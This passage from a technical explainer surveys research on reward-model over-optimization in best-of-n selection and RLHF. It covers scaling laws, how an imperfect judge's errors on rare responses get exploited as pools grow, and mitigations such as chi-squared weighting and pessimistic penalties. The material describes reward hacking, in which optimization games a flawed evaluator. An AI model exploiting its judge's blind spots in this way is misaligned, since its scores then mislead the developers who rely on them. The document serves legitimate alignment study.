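The judge's largest error in this example is to underrate the good answer by 0.28. This error is harmless because the judge still ranks the good answer above the fair one, which it underrates by 0.12. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes the simplest case of harmless error, in which a judge's score is always the true quality plus a constant. Such a judge ranks pools of any size perfectly.

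Wahi also calculates what best-of-n does with five possible outputs under each of two judges. The first judge overrates two outputs that together make up 4% of the model's responses. True quality starts at 0.31, peaks at 0.68 with pools of eight, and then falls towards 0.10. The second judge overrates a worthless output that makes up half of the responses. Quality then drops without improving first, and is down to 0.18 with pools of two.

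Quality rises and then falls as the pool grows only if the judge is mostly right about common responses and wrong about rare ones. Errors on rare responses are hard to find in advance. A developer who tested the judge in the three-answer example on random pairs would see the flawed answer in only 4% of them. If the flawed answer were a hundred times rarer, it would hardly appear in testing, but it would still win half the time in a pool of about 3,500.

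### A reward model in place of people

Measuring over-optimization requires knowing the true quality of many responses, which is expensive if people have to judge them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They labeled the response with the higher gold score in each pair as the preferred one, and trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then selected responses with one of the smaller models and recorded the gold scores of the winners.

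With best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed a simple law:

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the penalty weight of earlier sections). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using pools of up to 1,000 responses (a KL divergence of about 6 nats). They then tested it on pools of up to 60,000 (about 10 nats), and it predicted the results well.

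They link the two constants to two kinds of error. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus an independent random error for each response, and both follow normal distributions. Selecting for a high score then favors responses whose errors happen to raise their scores, as well as good responses. If quality and error vary equally, half of any gain in score is real on average. The winner of 16 responses scores 2.50 standard deviations of quality above average, but its true quality is only 1.25 above average. With 64 responses, the real gain rises to 1.66. The judge overstates the improvement, but a larger pool never does harm. Errors of this kind lower α.

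A decline therefore requires another kind of error, which β represents. Gao and colleagues attribute this error mainly to responses unlike those in the judge's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the judge may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. They did not test this interpretation separately.

### From the peak to a pool size

The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to ln n − 1 for large pools, the best pool size is approximately

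n = exp(1 + (α/(2β))²)

Small changes in the judge can move this a long way. The table uses three illustrative values for the position of the peak.

| d at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | Best pool size | Pool size at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 25 | 22,000 |
| 2.0 | 4.00 | 147 | 24 million |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 200 billion |

The curve is also flat near its top. If the best pool size is 147, a pool of 16 achieves 90% of the largest possible gain, and a pool of 1,000 achieves 95%. According to this law, a developer who compares 2 to 30 responses with a reasonable judge is more likely to stop short of the peak than to overshoot it. But the law describes an average over many prompts. For some prompts, quality may peak at four responses, as in the three-answer example, while for others it may still be improving at 1,000.

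A better judge raises the peak gold score. Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and more training data led to higher gold scores and less decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but reusing the same ones four times did not. The size of the model that generated the responses mattered much less. A model with 6 billion parameters had less to gain than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

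### How training data limits the useful pool

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used stronger models than Gao and colleagues and gave a formula for the effect of data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their judges had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the judges on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tried pools of up to 8,192 responses on 128 new prompts and recorded the best gold score each judge could reach.

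That peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the peak by about 40%. For the smallest judge, the data were not enough to distinguish this formula from plain logarithmic growth. The pattern held when a third of the labels were wrong, though the fit was looser.

Their theory explains why the two limits work alike. The gain can be no larger than

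σ × √(2 × the smaller of KL and ln(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a response in the training data is also a possible answer to the new prompt. Moving further from the reference model helps only until the KL divergence catches up with the logarithm of the amount of data. Because the KL divergence of best-of-n also grows with the logarithm of n, the largest useful pool should grow as a power of M. Their upper and lower bounds put it between the square root of M and M itself, apart from constant factors. The theory assumes normally distributed quality, which was not quite true of the gold scores, so the constants are not a recipe for choosing n.

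### Rise and fall is one shape among several

Khalaf and colleagues list four ways in which true quality can change as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They also derive a condition for the best n. Increasing n slightly moves probability from responses below a certain percentile of the judge's ranking to those above it. That percentile is exp(−1/n), which is 78% for pools of four and 94% for pools of 16. A larger pool helps as long as the responses above that percentile are better on average than those below it, with each response weighted by how much probability it gains or loses. As n grows, the result depends on a smaller and smaller group at the top of the ranking.

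One experiment used a judge that was wrong only about the responses it scored highest. When its errors were confined to the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature gave about 10% more true quality than plain best-of-n once pools reached about 50 responses. At that size, 92% of pools contain at least one response from the top 5%.

Khalaf and colleagues also prove that quality has at most one turning point, but they state this too generally, for any bounded measure of quality. Suppose the model in the three-answer example also produces a perfect answer once in 100,000 responses, and the judge gives it the top score. Quality then rises to 0.84 with pools of four, falls to about 0.40 with pools of 300, and rises again towards 1 with pools of a million. In practice, a single peak is a reasonable guess if the judge gets steadily less reliable towards the top of its ranking.

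The tuning method HedgeTune relies on true quality having a single peak as n, the number of responses compared, increases. It finds the n at which further selection stops helping by combining the judge's scores with true quality scores, which it needs only for a sample of responses.

### Average quality or win rate?

Two theoretical papers reach different but compatible conclusions about best-of-n with an imperfect judge, because they define success differently. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that it can fall short of the best possible method even with the ideal n. Sriraman and Block (2026) show that it is optimal, up to a logarithmic factor, when n is well chosen.

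Huang and colleagues measure success by average true quality. They measure the judge's error, ε, as the square root of its mean squared error on the reference model's responses. They compare best-of-n with some better model, and their coverage number C describes how much more likely that model makes its own responses than the reference model does, on average. With quality between 0 and 1 and constants left out, best-of-n falls short of the better model by at most

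C × ln(1/ε) / n + √n × ε

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a response as good as the better model's. The second grows because best-of-n can make any response up to n times as likely, so the mean squared error among the winners can be up to n times as large. The n that best balances the two terms leaves a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves one proportional to ε. If a developer cuts the judge's error to an eighth, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall falls to a quarter for best-of-n and to an eighth for the best method.

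This disadvantage disappears if the better model makes no response much more likely than the reference model does. Tasks with right or wrong answers meet this condition when the reference model is right reasonably often, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal for them.

Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate against the reference model, and the judge's error by how often it misranks two random responses. They argue that this suits preference training better, because developers usually have only comparisons and no true numerical reward. They also object that mean squared error can change without affecting any choice. In the three-answer example, adding 0.19 to every score cuts the mean squared error from 0.047 to 0.010, but the same responses still win and the pairwise error stays at 3.9%.

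Over-optimization is still possible by this measure. In the three-answer example, the win rate peaks at 67% with pools of five and falls to 21% with pools of 64.

The choice of measure matters most when a rare response is disastrous. Suppose the flawed answer has a quality of −10 instead of 0.4. Its win rate is unchanged because it was already the worst answer, so pools of five still look best by win rate. But average quality now drops immediately, from 0.54 with a single response to 0.40 with pools of two. Win rate is a sensible measure for ordinary chat, where a bad answer is merely annoying, but a poor one when a bad answer could do serious damage. Sriraman and Block show that a low pairwise error does not guarantee good average quality.

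### Making large pools safer

Like soft best-of-n, several other methods let a developer generate a large pool without putting all the weight on its highest score.

The simplest method, from Sriraman and Block, is to generate a pool and return a random response from the top 1/M of it. However large the pool, no response can become much more than M times as likely as it was before selection. In the three-answer example, a random choice from the top quarter of a pool of 64 gives an average quality of 0.86, compared with 0.54 for best-of-64 and 0.84 for best-of-4. But M still has to suit the judge. In a very large pool, choosing from the top half gives 0.88, the top sixteenth gives 0.74, and the top sixty-fourth gives only 0.40, because that group contains only flawed answers.

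Huang and colleagues' method also takes account of how far apart the scores are. It multiplies each response's probability by

the larger of 0 and (score − cutoff) / β

where β sets the strength of selection and the cutoff makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the solution to maximizing the judge's score with a penalty on chi-squared divergence, which punishes large increases in probability more heavily than KL divergence does. With β = 0.05, the flawed answer becomes 2.3 times as likely as in the reference model, because its score is barely higher than the good answer's. Best-of-64 makes it 36 times as likely.

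The method estimates the cutoff from a pool of responses, then accepts or rejects responses at random according to their weights. It achieves the best possible guarantee for average quality, but the number of responses it needs grows as 1/ε, compared with ε^(−2/3) for best-of-n at its optimal pool size. Huang and colleagues tested it on GSM8K math problems with Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, and a budget of 8,192 responses per problem. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to taking one response.

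| Judge | Best-of-8,192 | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The method prevented the damage from the weakest judge and made little difference with the two strongest. The comparison also favors it, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for their method but did not allow a smaller pool for best-of-n. Sriraman and Block observe that in those experiments, best-of-n with a well-chosen n was mostly either more accurate or needed less compute. They also prove that the chi-squared method can have a far worse win rate than their own method.

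Pessimistic selection instead lowers scores where the judge is likely to be unreliable. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. They then subtract a penalty from each response's score in proportion to the network's prediction error, because a large error probably means the response is unusual. They consider the chi-squared method too conservative because it holds back all unusual responses, whether or not the judge is likely to be wrong about them.

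They trained the second network only on GSM8K problems, with responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OASST as the judge. The table gives accuracy at the best pool size and at 512 responses.

| Test | Judge alone: best, then 512 | Judge with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

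On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. On the other two tests, choosing the most typical response and ignoring the judge worked better than any use of the judge's score. That result is at least as much evidence that the judge was poor on those problems as it is evidence that the penalty is valuable. In a separate comparison on GSM8K with 512 responses, a weak penalty gave 72.5% and a stronger one gave 81.0%. Computing the penalty takes about as much compute as running the reward model again. The developer must also train the second network beforehand, which requires prompts but no labels.

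These safeguards all make rare responses somewhat less likely to be selected, even when a rare response is the best one. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, choosing at random from the top quarter of a large pool succeeds only 4% of the time, while best-of-64 with a perfect judge succeeds 47% of the time. A developer with a reliable checker would therefore do better without the safeguard.

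### Does the same thing happen in training?

Most of this evidence, including the experiments by Huang, Khalaf, Yu and their colleagues, concerns selection at use time, when the model's weights stay fixed and the system generates a new pool for every answer. Aouad and colleagues also calculated the ideal result of KL-penalized reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled responses. They found the same dependence on data but did not train a model towards that result.

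Gao and colleagues did train models, using PPO, and gold scores again rose and then fell. The curve had a different form:

gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both in improving the model and in over-optimizing it. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the result of the last one, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas for best-of-n it grows only with ln n. A KL value that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal judge scores, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on gold scores as stopping earlier, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

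The decline also appears in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. These experiments related win rate to divergence from the reference model, not to pool size. Xiao and colleagues found a decline when they trained DPO on pairs from very large pools, which is more direct evidence about pool size. However, rejected responses that were too easy to tell apart from the chosen ones explain that decline at least as well as errors in the judge do.

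When a model is trained on winners, pool size affects which answers it learns to imitate. A model that imitated the winners perfectly would reproduce the judge's errors along with its good choices. In the three-answer example, one round of perfect imitation with pools of four raises quality to 0.84. A second round with the same judge lowers it to 0.76 and a third to 0.54, because three rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to one round of best-of-64. A small pool therefore doesn't protect against the judge's errors if the developer keeps reusing the same judge.

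Real models learn the distribution of winning responses only partly, which delays the decline. In the RAFT experiments, people still preferred the model trained with the larger pools after ten or more rounds, so any over-optimization had not yet outweighed the gains.

Developers can also retrain the judge between rounds on new comparisons that include the responses the model has begun to favor. Gao and colleagues estimate that, in reinforcement learning, dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new judge for each, would add β × d × ln k to the final gold score. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but they did not test this.
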